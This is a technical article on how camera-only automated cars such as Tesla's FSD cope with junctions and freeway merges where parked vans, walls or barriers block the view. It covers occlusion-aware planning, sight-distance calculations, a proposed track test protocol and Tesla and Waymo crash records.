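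The gain over the safety filter was in comfort rather than in avoiding the crash. Comfort still matters, because a car that brakes hard at every crest or hedge for no visible reason risks being hit from behind. The guarantee also assumes that the car perfectly detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden traffic keeps to the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. One of these assumptions fails when the camera's estimate of a distant car's speed is uncertain, or when a driver does 60 in a 35 mph zone. The researchers suggest treating the edge of the visible area as hidden too, to allow for poor perception.

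A crest is also easier than a junction in that a car on a single lane can always avoid a collision by braking. At the stop sign, braking works only until the commit point, because after that it leaves the car in the path of traffic. The planner's worst-case test would therefore let the car creep as far as the commit point, and go farther only if its view is long enough for it to get all the way across.

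### When caution stops the car for good

The B-pillar camera never gets that view at the parked vans. A planner that assumes the worst case will stop at the commit point and stay there indefinitely, even if the road is empty, a situation engineers call deadlock.

In Narksri's simulation of the narrower of two junctions, with the sensor on the roof, a baseline planner assumed that a vehicle was always approaching at 8.3 m/s from just beyond the visible road. The car stopped at the entrance, where its view gave only 0.7 seconds of warning, but it needed about 2.5 seconds to cross. Nothing about the situation could change while the car stood still, so it was still there when the simulation ended. With the same planner, the car crossed the wider junction without stopping.

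The Argo AI patent describes a "proceed override", which can come from a person or from a timer that runs out after a set wait. A person who can see more than the car does might have a good reason to send it on. But waiting longer doesn't make the hidden road any safer, so an expired timer is not a good reason to go.

Wang and colleagues would accept a small risk, which at least makes the compromise explicit. But this doesn't help much at 300 vehicles an hour, because keeping the chance of a hidden vehicle below 1 percent means leaving no more than 1.8 metres of the required view unseen.

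Drivers on the main road can often see the car's nose before its sensors can detect them, and Narksri's answer makes use of this. To model how those drivers might respond, he used recordings of 18 people driving an instrumented car through a residential part of Nagoya. Five were driving instructors, four were 65 or older and nine were ordinary drivers. They made 232 crossings of four blind junctions, mostly approaching at about 8 m/s, just under the speed limit. Clustering software sorted the speed records into three groups, by whether the driver kept a steady speed, slowed down or braked more sharply.

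In the planner, every imagined hidden vehicle starts out cruising. Its driver reacts after seeing the car's nose clearly for 2.3 seconds. If braking at 1.5 m/s² or less is enough to stop before the junction, the driver yields. Otherwise the driver slows a little and goes through first. At the narrow junction, the car stopped with its nose at the corner and waited a few seconds, until all the imagined vehicles nearby had either passed or started to yield. Then it crossed, and its view widened as it went.

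An earlier version of the planner used the same idea only for creeping forward. Once the car had been visible at the stop line for 1.2 seconds, it could move up to 6 metres forward. The settings imply that it reached about 1.4 m/s within the first metre and then slowed gradually to a stop. Narksri compared the car with an instructor with more than 15 years' experience, who drove through two junctions eight times each. Both paused at the line, crept out and then accelerated, at similar speeds throughout. The automated car never left the line when the planner didn't assume that other drivers would react.

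### Making other drivers responsible

The obvious objection to creeping forward is that the car resolves the deadlock by making another driver brake. The driver on the main road has priority, which under the EU rule generally means not having to slow down, and may never have agreed to watch for cars edging out at every corner.

The driving data give only limited support for assuming that people will yield, because they show how 18 drivers approached blind junctions, not how they reacted when a car's nose appeared. Narksri assumes that drivers who see the nose will yield. Two of the four junctions also had mandatory stops, so some drivers probably braked sharply to obey a sign. Steady cruising was also common enough to form its own group.

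Even a small share of drivers who don't react is a problem for a fleet. Suppose 60 metres of road are hidden, with the 28 percent chance of a vehicle, and one driver in 20 is looking at a phone and doesn't yield. A car that crosses as if everyone will yield would then meet one of these drivers in 1.4 percent of crossings. A fleet that made 1,000 such crossings a day would have 14 of these encounters, though most would be near misses rather than crashes.

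Human drivers turn into short gaps all the time too, and junctions like the ones in Nagoya would hardly work if they didn't. Drivers on the main road slow down to let them in. A car that stayed where it was would also create risks, because drivers behind it would lose patience and go around.

Narksri's two planners depend on other drivers in quite different ways. The earlier one creeps out a little to be seen, leaving room for others to pass, and waits for a sufficient view before it crosses. Creeping out this way barely inconveniences other drivers and gives them useful information. The later planner crosses because it has calculated that hidden drivers must have seen it. If that calculation is wrong, the car is already in the way when the error becomes apparent.

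Higher traffic speeds make the later approach much harder to justify at the example stop sign. At 8.3 m/s (about 19 mph), a driver who takes 2.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s² stops in about 42 metres. At 35 mph, the same driver needs 117 metres, nearly the whole sight distance that the US standard requires for a left turn. A driver on a slow residential street who notices the creeping car's nose late can still stop by braking harder, but a driver on the faster road has much less room to do so. A camera whose view ends 12 feet away can't check whether anyone has begun to brake.

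## Merging where the view is blocked or behind the car

A merging car has to fit between fast-moving vehicles that approach from behind and to the side. A car that can't see far enough at a side street can stay stopped and keep looking, but stopping on a freeway ramp makes merging harder because the car then has to pull out from rest in front of fast traffic.

Stopping also surprises the drivers behind. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Design Handbook for Older Drivers and Pedestrians* (2001), slowing or stopping to look for a gap, or relying on mirrors alone, makes a crash more likely. The handbook cites a survey of 692 older drivers in which 25 percent said they stopped on the ramp before merging.

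### How speed changes the view a car needs

If a car enters at 40 mph and traffic in the near lane is moving at 65 mph, the closing speed is 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second. With 100 metres (330 feet) of view to the rear, a vehicle will draw level about 9 seconds after it comes into view. If the car starts from nearly a standstill, the closing speed is 29 metres per second and that time falls to about 3.4 seconds.

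The warning time doesn't settle whether the car can go, because the car gains speed in the meantime. If it accelerates steadily at a rate *a*, the closing speed *u* falls to zero and averages half its starting value. While that happens, the vehicle behind gains

*u*² ÷ (2*a*)

If a car accelerates at 1.46 m/s², the average for turning drivers, a vehicle approaching from behind at 65 mph gains 43 metres on it before their speeds match if the car starts at 40 mph, and 289 metres if it starts from a standstill. The table adds half a second of reaction time and leaves a one-second gap (29 metres) between the vehicles once their speeds match. It ignores the few metres between the camera and the rear bumper. The last column matters if the car has to give up on the merge, and assumes the same reaction time and braking at 3 m/s².

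| Entry speed | Warning from 100 m | View needed, average acceleration | View needed, brisk acceleration (3 m/s²) | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 mph | 22 s | 38 m | 35 m | 113 m |
| 40 mph | 8.9 s | 77 m | 55 m | 62 m |
| 25 mph | 5.6 s | 148 m | 91 m | 26 m |
| Near standstill | 3.4 s | 333 m | 184 m | almost none |

With 100 metres of view, a car entering at 40 mph can merge without making anyone brake, but a car starting from rest can't, even if it accelerates briskly.

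### A ramp behind a wall

On many ramps, a barrier, bridge wall or slope hides the main road until the two run side by side, nearly parallel. A vehicle 100 metres back in the next lane is then only about 2 degrees from directly behind. The fender camera on that side, which Tesla once rated at 100 metres, points 45 degrees back, so the vehicle appears near the edge of its picture. The rear camera faces the vehicle more directly, but Not a Tesla App gives its range as only 50 metres, which allows 4.5 seconds of warning in the 40 mph example.

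After the wall ends, the view grows steadily. If the camera is *w* metres to the side of the wall, the middle of the near lane is *m* metres beyond it, and the camera has travelled *p* metres past its end, the camera can see back

*p* × (1 + *m* ÷ *w*)

With *w* at 2 metres and *m* at 3, each metre of travel adds 2.5 metres of view. The camera has to travel 40 metres past the end of the wall to see 100 metres back, which takes 2.2 seconds at 40 mph. Driving half a metre closer to the wall shortens the distance to 33 metres.

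The camera's position along the car's body hardly matters here. Mounting it a metre farther forward would add 2.5 metres of view, but the moving car gains that much in less than a tenth of a second. For the same reason, a driver gains almost nothing by leaning forward.

Height can matter more if the obstruction is a low barrier. Suppose the barrier is 1.07 metres (42 inches) high and the fender camera is 0.9 metres above a level road. With the same sideways distances, the camera can see only the top 17 centimetres of a saloon in the near lane. At 100 metres, that strip is about 3 pixels tall on a newer Tesla camera. Road designers assume a driver's eyes are 3.5 feet (1.07 metres) above the road, which is level with the top of the barrier, so the driver can see the top 43 centimetres of the saloon.

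A driver on such a ramp usually glances across at the main road early, checks the door mirror once the wall ends, and looks over the shoulder before moving over. A look backward typically lasts two to three seconds, and in that time a car at 40 mph travels roughly 45 metres while the driver is not watching the road ahead. A car with cameras on all sides can watch the road ahead and behind at the same time.

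In *Now or never* (2026), Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues studied how people divide their attention when merging. They showed 24 volunteers videos from a car in a merging lane, with a vehicle approaching in the side mirror 4 or 6 seconds away. The volunteers pressed one key to merge in front of it and another to let it pass. They accepted gaps considerably faster than they rejected them. When the lane was about to run out, those who spent more of the time looking at the mirror were less likely to accept. This suggests that human merging decisions depend partly on where the driver is looking, but the experiment can't show whether looking longer made people cautious or doubtful people looked longer. The volunteers also didn't have to steer.

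### A yield sign at a sharp angle

Some slip lanes curve past a traffic island and meet the main road at a sharp angle, with a yield sign instead of an acceleration lane. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the US national manual of road signs, allows a yield sign at a merge where drivers have too little room to accelerate or cannot see far enough.

If the car meets the road at 45 degrees, traffic approaches from 135 degrees to the left of straight ahead, in the centre of the left fender camera's picture. At 80 degrees, the traffic would be covered mainly by the B-pillar camera, as it is at an ordinary side street. On a curved slip lane, an approaching vehicle can pass from one camera's picture to the other's as the car turns, so the software has to recognise that both show the same vehicle.

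Signs or shrubs on the island, or a bus in the next lane, can block the view. The fender camera is about 3 feet ahead of an upright driver's eyes, so at this kind of junction it often sees past an obstruction slightly sooner.

An angle of 135 degrees is awkward for a person because it is too far round to see comfortably by turning the eyes and neck, and too far to the side for a normally adjusted door mirror. Drivers twist their shoulders, or lean forward to change what the mirror shows. If the mirror is half a metre to the side of the eyes and 60 centimetres ahead, leaning forward 20 centimetres swings the reflected view outward by about 12 degrees. Seeing at this angle is especially hard for older drivers with stiff necks, and a driver looking back may not notice that the car in front has stopped. A Tesla probably has a better view than most drivers here, but its software must also judge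 the speed of approaching traffic well.

### A short ramp that ends at a stop sign

Older parkways sometimes have ramps with a stop sign and almost no acceleration lane. The sign manual recommends considering a stop sign where the view is so restricted that drivers have to stop to see traffic properly. It also provides a "NO MERGE AREA" plaque for ramps where drivers would expect an acceleration lane.

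Which camera faces the traffic depends on the angle at which the car stops. If the car is almost parallel to the road, the fender camera has the best view, but a wall, a guardrail or a curve in the main road may shorten that view. If the car is closer to perpendicular, the B-pillar camera has the better view, but its long setback is again a disadvantage. Human drivers stop at a slight angle if there is room, lean forward and turn to look out of the side window.

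Creeping works at this ramp because the car is meant to stop. But once the view opens, the car needs to see 333 metres of road to merge at an average driver's acceleration, or 184 metres at a brisk rate. Even at 6 m/s², which requires a quick electric car and a dry road, it would need about 114 metres. With only 100 metres of view, it has to rely on another driver braking or moving over.

### Planning for traffic that isn't in view yet

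Creeping is counterproductive on a ramp where traffic is moving. A car that slows from 40 mph to a crawl has longer to look, but it then needs to see more than four times as far to merge, and it risks being hit from behind.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) shows how much this depends on the speed of the main road. In its simulation, a car merged at a T-junction where a container hid the traffic until the car was about 2 metres from the lane.

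A planner that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed for 2.1 seconds, then braked as hard as it could and still couldn't avoid a collision unless the other driver reacted. Another planner, which assumed that a vehicle was hidden from view, stopped in time when there was one and otherwise slowed to about 2.4 m/s (5 mph) before merging.

The speed limit on that road was 14 m/s (31 mph), so a car merging at 2.4 m/s needs to see about 66 metres at average acceleration. With traffic at 65 mph, it would need to see about 286 metres, so slowing down until the view opens is sensible in a town but a poor plan on a freeway.

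Assuming the hidden lane is empty is no better. If a freeway lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour at 65 mph, a hidden 100-metre stretch has a 68 percent chance of containing at least one. The planner should model a hypothetical vehicle at the edge of its view and have the car arrive at a speed that lets it respond safely to one.

Matching the traffic's speed early reduces the view the car needs, but it also lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose the acceleration lane is 150 metres long and starts where the wall ends, and the car holds its speed until it decides:

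- At 40 mph, the car has the 77 metres of view it needs after 31 metres. It can wait until 88 metres before braking to a stop, which leaves 3.2 seconds to choose.
- At 55 mph, it has enough view after 15 metres but must brake by 37 metres, which leaves 0.9 seconds.
- At 65 mph, it can no longer stop before the lane ends, even if it brakes as soon as the wall does.

On a short merge lane, the fastest approach isn't necessarily the safest. The car doesn't always have to stop when it abandons a gap. It may be able to slow slightly and merge behind the vehicle it was trying to get ahead of, but only if there is space there. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) models merging as a series of decisions in which the car either accepts a gap or keeps accelerating, and treats a forced merge at the end of the lane as a serious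 safety concern.

Tesla's software once explicitly accounted for unseen traffic at merges. The 2021 notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.5 Release Notes* mention "considering possible merging objects beyond visibility", which could mean traffic on the road the Tesla was joining, vehicles joining the Tesla's road, or both. Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v11 Release Notes* later listed better gap selection and the use of lane geometry and coarse map data. Tesla has since replaced much of that software. In its current manual, Tesla still lists "merges onto high-traffic, high-speed roads" among the situations where the driver may need to intervene. Tesla also tells drivers that the blind-spot camera display doesn't replace shoulder checks.

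Research on automated merging has often ignored blocked views. *Autonomous Ramp Merge Maneuver Based on Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Action Space* (2018) trained a simulated car to join a 65 mph highway with full knowledge of the surrounding traffic, and described this assumption as far from realistic. Planners that allow for hidden vehicles, such as the one in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), mostly deal with intersections. Their methods should apply to ramps, but a planner that works at 20 mph may not have enough time or space at 65 mph.

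Some researchers use radio to make up for the blocked view. In *Z-Merge* (2025), roadside units send merging cars traffic information for three zones: the main road before the merge, the merging area and the ramp. A car could use this to choose its speed before it sees the main road, though a zone's average speed doesn't show whether a particular gap is empty. *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024) considers direct messages between vehicles, which can travel several hundred metres and so reach the car while it is still at the start of the ramp.

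### What the UN rule assumes about an unseen vehicle

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers supervised driving systems, has a rule for lane changes when the system detects nothing behind. The system must assume that a vehicle is at the edge of its actual rearward detection range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 km/h (81 mph), whichever is lower. The lane change must not force that vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, or to come closer than the distance the merging car covers in one second. If the merging car holds a speed *v* and the closing speed is *u*, the range it needs is

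0.4*u* + *u*² ÷ 6 + *v*

On a 65 mph road, a range of 100 metres allows lane changes at about 15 mph or faster, and 50 metres allows them at about 36 mph or faster. On a 130 km/h road, those minimum speeds rise to 33 mph and 56 mph. They are much lower than the earlier table would allow because the rule assumes the other driver will brake. If a wall shortens the view, it is sensible to read the rule's "actual" range as shrinking too.

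*Sensor performance test Sample Clauses*, on the contracts site Law Insider, reproduces an older UN rule on automated lane changes that requires a rearward sensor range of at least 55 metres. The test uses a small motorcycle approaching from behind at 120 km/h, which is a difficult target for a camera.

*Tesla brings FSD Supervised to the Netherlands* (McDee, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, followed Regulation 171 when it approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. But RDW stresses that the European and American versions aren't comparable, so the approval isn't evidence of how FSD (Supervised) merges in Texas.

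Tesla's *Article 39* safety data show 99 percent fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes with FSD (Supervised) than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This is good evidence about ordinary lane changes, but it only weakly supports conclusions about hidden ramps, because a car changing lanes is usually already close to the speed of traffic and has an open view behind, and a driver was supervising.

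### Where rear-side radar or lidar would help

Range alone doesn't justify adding another sensor. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) gives typical maximum ranges of 200 metres for car radar and lidar and 250 metres for cameras, though a Tesla's rear-facing cameras may fall well short of that. A sensor that reliably covered 200 metres behind the car would let it merge from a standstill with brisk acceleration.

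Radar's main advantage is that it measures closing speed directly. In the 40 mph example, a vehicle doing 75 mph arrives in 6.4 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for one doing 65. A merging car that accelerates at the average rate needs 125 metres of view to match 75 mph and 77 metres to match 65, so the 100 metres it has is enough only for the slower vehicle. Over half a second, the faster vehicle's image on a newer Tesla camera widens by 2.8 pixels and the slower one's by 2.0. A camera can measure that difference in good conditions, but radar measures closing speed more easily, especially in rain or darkness.

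A rear-side radar would have to separate lanes that are only about 2 degrees apart at 100 metres, and guardrails can produce misleading echoes. Lidar separates the lanes more easily. No published road test seems to isolate the benefit of either sensor at ramps, so its size is uncertain. The benefit is probably largest on short ramps with an open view and fast traffic, where a small error in speed uses up most of the margin.

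## How to test a camera-only car at blind junctions

An evaluator can recreate the example stop-sign junction on a test track with a painted junction layout, a row of vans and a foam car on a low motorised platform. The platform moves the foam car along the main road at a set speed, and the test car can hit it without hurting anyone. Traffic on a public road is more realistic, but the evaluator doesn't know what was behind the vans on the runs that went well.

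### Setting up the corner

The evaluator measures the sideways distance from the camera to the end of the vans, the distance from the vans' edge to the middle of the near lane, and the height of the vans. The earlier formula then gives the visible distance for each bumper position. To check the result, someone can carry a marker pole along the main road while the evaluator notes where the pole is when it first appears in the car's recorded video.

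The gap between the vans and the lane matters more than anything else the evaluator can change. The table gives the predicted bumper position when each viewpoint first has a 386-foot view to the left. The predictions assume the earlier setbacks, 6 feet between the viewpoint and the end of the vans, and a foam car 6 feet wide in the middle of a 12-foot lane.

| Gap between vans and lane | B-pillar camera | Driver leaning forward | Camera in the bumper corner |
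|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 ft into the foam car's path | 2.9–3.6 ft into the path | 2.6 ft short of the path |
| 4.5 ft | 1.0 ft into the path | 1.0–1.7 ft short | 7.2 ft short |
| 7 ft | 1.5 ft short | 3.5–4.2 ft short | 9.7 ft short |

The 4.5-foot gap is the most useful setting because a leaning driver should be able to see the hidden foam car from there, but the pillar camera should not. If a camera-only car crosses at that gap every time without getting in the foam car's way, either the estimated setback is wrong or the car is using some cue other than a direct view.

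Each gap needs testing with cross traffic at 25, 35 and 45 mph, in daylight, at night with the foam car's headlights on, and at night under a street lamp with its headlights off. That makes 27 combinations. Each combination needs 16 runs, 12 with the foam car coming and four with an empty road, for a total of 432. At five minutes a run, each car or group of drivers needs 36 hours on the track.

In the runs with traffic, the foam car should be 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds from the junction when the test car's bumper draws level with the vans' edge. The evaluator runs each timing once with the foam car coming from the left and once from the right, in random order so that human drivers can't learn the sequence.

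In a few extra runs, testers can replace the vans with a hedge or a parked saloon, and the foam car with a motorcycle-sized target. They can also park the foam car out of sight at night with its headlights shining on a wall across the road, then repeat the run with the headlights off. If the test car waits longer with the lights on, it is probably responding to the glow.

A supervised system needs someone in the driver's seat. That person should watch the road but leave the controls alone unless something other than the foam car is at risk, because otherwise the results will reflect the supervisor's driving as well as the software's.

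### What to record

Satellite positioning with a local correction signal can locate the bumper to within a few centimetres. The evaluator can calculate five measures from the positions of the bumper and the foam car.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Intrusion at the commit point | How far the bumper is past the vans when the car can no longer stop short of the foam car's path, and how much road its camera can see at that moment |
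| Smallest time gap | The fewest seconds between the test car leaving a spot and the foam car reaching it |
| Forced braking | How hard a driver in the foam car's place would have had to brake |
| Needless waiting | Seconds spent stationary with a full view and a long enough gap on both sides |
| Deadlock | The car is still waiting after two minutes on an empty road |

The two-minute limit is arbitrary, but every car has to be tested with the same limit, and with the same reaction time and braking rate to define the commit point.

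The foam car doesn't brake, so the evaluator has to calculate what a real driver would have needed to do. Rearranging Elli and Weast's formula gives

braking needed = speed ÷ (2 × (time gap − reaction time))

Suppose the foam car is travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) and a real driver would take 1.5 seconds to react, as the EU rule assumes. If the test car enters its path with a 6-second gap, the driver would have to brake at 1.7 m/s². With a 4-second gap, the driver would have to brake at 3.1 m/s², slightly more than the EU rule allows, and with a 3-second gap, at 5.2 m/s². These figures are for a complete stop, so they overstate the braking needed when the test car is already moving out of the way.

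Some waiting is harmless. In CleanTechnica's *What Tesla “Full Self Driving” V14 Still Can’t Do* (2026), Fritz Hasler, an owner in Wisconsin, says his Model Y stops completely at a stop sign and waits about 1.5 seconds. If cars are passing, it sets off right after the last one. When Hasler can tell that nothing is coming, he usually presses the accelerator lightly to skip the pause. He is then making the decision for the software, and a count of takeovers might not include these presses.

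### Human drivers and a car with corner sensors

The human comparison needs at least 24 ordinary drivers in the same model of car, each making 18 of the 432 runs. They shouldn't know that the test is about leaning, because people who have just heard about it will probably lean more than usual. Few of Wade and Hammond's drivers moved their heads around the pillar. A smaller set of runs, with drivers told to lean as far as they can, would show the best a person can manage.

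The second comparison is with a car that has a side-facing camera or radar at each front corner. That car will almost certainly have different software and acceleration too, so if it does better, the sensors may not be the reason.

The evaluator can get around this by moving the vans. Only the relative positions of the camera, the vans and the lane affect the view, so moving the vans 2 feet farther from the lane has almost the same effect as moving the camera 2 feet forward. Suppose the front of the test car enters the path by a foot with a 4.5-foot gap, but stays a foot clear of it with a 6.5-foot gap. A camera mounted 2 feet farther forward would probably have kept the car out of the path at the original corner.

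The evaluator should also repeat some runs without vans. If the car still pulls out into short gaps, the cause is poor measurement or a poor decision, because nothing blocks its view.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

If a car fails on a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it gets through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

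*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

With 300 clean runs, the limit is about 1 percent.

| Claim: the car fails less often than | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The test has 324 runs with traffic. If the car fails none of them, the result would support an upper limit of about 0.9 percent on its failure rate. Supporting a limit of 1 percent takes 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one failure, or 628 with two.

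A 1 percent limit is far too loose for a driverless service, because a fleet making 1,000 such crossings a day could fail ten times a day and still be within it. Forcing another driver to brake harder than 3 m/s² is a more useful definition of failure than a collision, because almost any test short enough to run will have no collisions.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but they won't be. In a road trial of FSD, the car began weaving almost every time it approached one small bridge (University of Queensland, 2026). A tester would learn little about other bridges from a hundred passes over that one. Similarly, a car that handles a blind corner correctly at one combination of gap, speed and light will probably do so all twelve times.

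Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of runs in each combination and *ρ* is how strongly their results agree, from 0 to 1. With *m* at 12 and *ρ* at 0.5, the 324 runs are worth only about 50 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.9 to about 6 percent. Testing more kinds of corner therefore helps more than repeating the same ones. A major software update means starting again.

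Measuring the effect of camera placement takes far fewer runs than proving that a car is safe. If the bumper's position at the first full view varies by about a foot from run to run, half a dozen runs with each viewpoint would usually be enough to detect a 2-foot difference.

### How each fault shows

A car that noses out too far will do so on nearly every run at the same corner, whether or not anything is coming. With a B-pillar camera, it should stop with about 8½ feet of its body past the vans. If the evaluator moves the vans back and the car still stops the same distance past them, it is nosing out to see around them.

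A car that hesitates after committing starts to pull out, slows or stops with its nose already in the lane, and then moves again. Usually a vehicle has just come into view, or the software has revised its estimate of a vehicle's speed. If the hesitation disappears when the vans are gone, the car was probably committing before it could see far enough.

Pulling out without enough road in view is the hardest fault to detect, because on an empty road it looks like confident driving. The evaluator has to compare the length of road in view at the commit point with the length the car needs, which is about 455 feet for a left turn at average acceleration into 35 mph traffic. A car that commits with 60 feet in view is relying on luck, even if it gets across. On the quiet road described earlier, where each crossing has a 2.2 percent chance of a hidden vehicle, a car that always went would have about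 an even chance of making 30 crossings without meeting one.

A car that never pulls out scores perfectly on every measure except waiting and deadlock. It would pass all 324 runs with traffic, so the test needs the empty-road runs too. Deadlock with the vans right at the lane isn't clearly a fault, because a car with B-pillar cameras can't safely get a full view there and would do better to take another route. With a 7-foot gap, the car can get its view safely, so deadlock means the planner is too cautious.

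Poor speed measurement is easiest to spot with the vans removed. A car that measures speed poorly will accept about the same distance whether the foam car is doing 25 or 45 mph, so its time gaps get shorter as the traffic gets faster.

### What regulators and Tesla have tested

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has for years tested whether a car brakes for a child dummy that runs out from behind parked vehicles. This is useful, but the test car is on the main road, and the result depends on braking rather than on when to pull out. The 9-metre side range in China's new requirements doesn't test pulling out either.

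RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, did more than 1,000 test runs of its own before approving FSD (Supervised), according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The approval covered driving in general, so blind junctions can have been only part of the testing. Even if every run had been at a different blind junction and finished without a failure, the results would support only a failure rate below about 0.3 percent.

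Tesla has published more detail about its own tests, which it ran on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. A trained driver supervised every run, and a test counted as a failure if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or legal. Drivers took over in 572 of 73,230 intersection tests (0.8 percent) and 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests (7.1 percent). Tesla classified none of the failures as safety-critical.

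The stop-sign result is surprisingly poor, but it may have nothing to do with blocked views. A takeover counts as the same failure whether the car was about to roll through the sign or was creeping into traffic. A pass is also ambiguous, because a car that pulls out without a view of the hidden road still passes if that road happens to be empty.

The 2,707 stop-sign tests also probably cover only 20 to 30 different stop signs, because Tesla drove the same six routes 611 times and met an average of 4.4 stop signs per run. The results varied a lot between groups of tests, each apparently from a single route. In daylight, drivers took over in 69 of 582 stop-sign tests in one group and 12 of 855 in another.

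### Tesla's record on the road

In the Netherlands, cars using FSD had three collisions in 7 million kilometres off the highway between April and June 2026, according to Tesla North (2026). Manually driven Teslas had 109 in 152.9 million kilometres, which is equivalent to about five in 7 million. Tesla presents this as 1.6 times safer, but a system exactly as safe as the manual drivers would have three or fewer collisions over the FSD distance about 27 percent of the time. Three collisions are also too few to reveal a pattern at blind junctions.

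The North American dataset is much larger. Tesla reports that on arterial roads, cars using FSD had 69 percent fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. On local access roads, which include most side streets like the one in the example, they had only 40 percent fewer. The smaller benefit there could partly reflect blind corners, reversing cars or children playing. Tesla acknowledges that its comparison doesn't control for light, weather or how often cars make unprotected turns, and that drivers may choose to use FSD on easier trips.

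Tesla claims a 25-fold drop in critical interventions with version 15, though Nedelea notes that it states no baseline. The claim is even harder to apply to blind junctions. A 25-fold drop would leave 4 percent of the old interventions. If blind junctions caused 4 percent of interventions before, the claim could be true with no improvement at blind junctions, provided every other cause had disappeared.

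Federal crash reports can be incomplete because manufacturers can redact them. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, in July 2025. A 2019 Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda that was turning left, killing the Honda's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field. Local news stories didn't mention driver assistance, but Tesla had told the federal government that driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". Tesla also redacted parts of its report.

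This is a serious failure at a stop sign, but the car never stopped, so it isn't evidence about creeping past an obstruction. A measurement error or a fault in the car's decision could explain it, and the driver also failed to intervene.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Tesla's customers also drove many more miles with FSD, and a larger share of those miles in cities, but Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. The total covers city crashes of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many happened at blind junctions.

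The Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be independently tested FSD around Brussels. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the test in September, and *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) described it again in November. In 55 percent of the 30 km/h zones, FSD averaged 44 km/h. It displayed the wrong limit in 90 percent of them. It repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, and the supervising driver had to abort the manoeuvre several times. Elsewhere, it often gave way to pedestrians and cyclists without prompting.

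These results concern speed limits and traffic rules rather than views past parked vans, but speed matters a great deal when someone pulls out of a blind side street. With a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in about 10 metres from 30 km/h and 19 metres from 44 km/h.

Owners' anecdotes about cars creeping into traffic are a good guide to which junctions to test, but they rarely include how much road the camera could see or how far away the other vehicle was. Owners also have more reason to post about a frightening crossing than an uneventful one.

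### Waymo's collisions with hidden road users

Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, and they have still hit people and vehicles that something hid from them. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* lists three such collisions, all with only minor injuries:

- In October 2023, a Waymo collided with a car that a city bus had hidden at an intersection in San Francisco.
- In February 2024, a Waymo hit a cyclist behind a delivery truck, also in San Francisco.
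- In April 2024, an SUV that had stopped in the next lane before an intersection in Phoenix hid a left-turning vehicle, which crossed the Waymo's path.

The February collision most resembles the stop-sign example. The car had stopped at a four-way stop and moved off on its turn as a truck came through from the opposite direction. Waymo told Gizmodo that the cyclist was "occluded by the truck", followed close behind it and turned left across the car's path. The car braked hard once the cyclist was fully visible, but too late to avoid the collision.

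The copy of the federal report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* gives the Waymo's speed as 11 mph. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 3 metres to stop from that speed, but less than 1 metre from 5 mph. A planner that allowed for a possible cyclist hidden behind the truck could have moved off more slowly until it could see that the space was clear.

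The best-documented case is a collision between an unoccupied Waymo and a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign near a school, in the lane opposite the Waymo. The girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. The girl had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

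According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the federal crash report also gives 6 mph. Waymo estimates, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both brake at 8 m/s², the human starting to brake about a quarter of a second later would account for the difference.

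A faster reaction therefore probably made the collision much less serious. But Waymo compared its car with a driver in the "same situation", which presumably means one also going 17 mph. A careful parent who knew that children were getting out of cars might have been driving more slowly.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Braking distance depends on the square of speed, so the distance in which a car slows from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it completely from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. The collision happened about 40 feet after the end of a 15 mph school zone, where the limit rose to 25 mph. If the girl had emerged at the same distance in front of a car still doing 15 mph, it would probably have stopped in time. This is only a rough comparison, because a lower speed would also have changed the timing.

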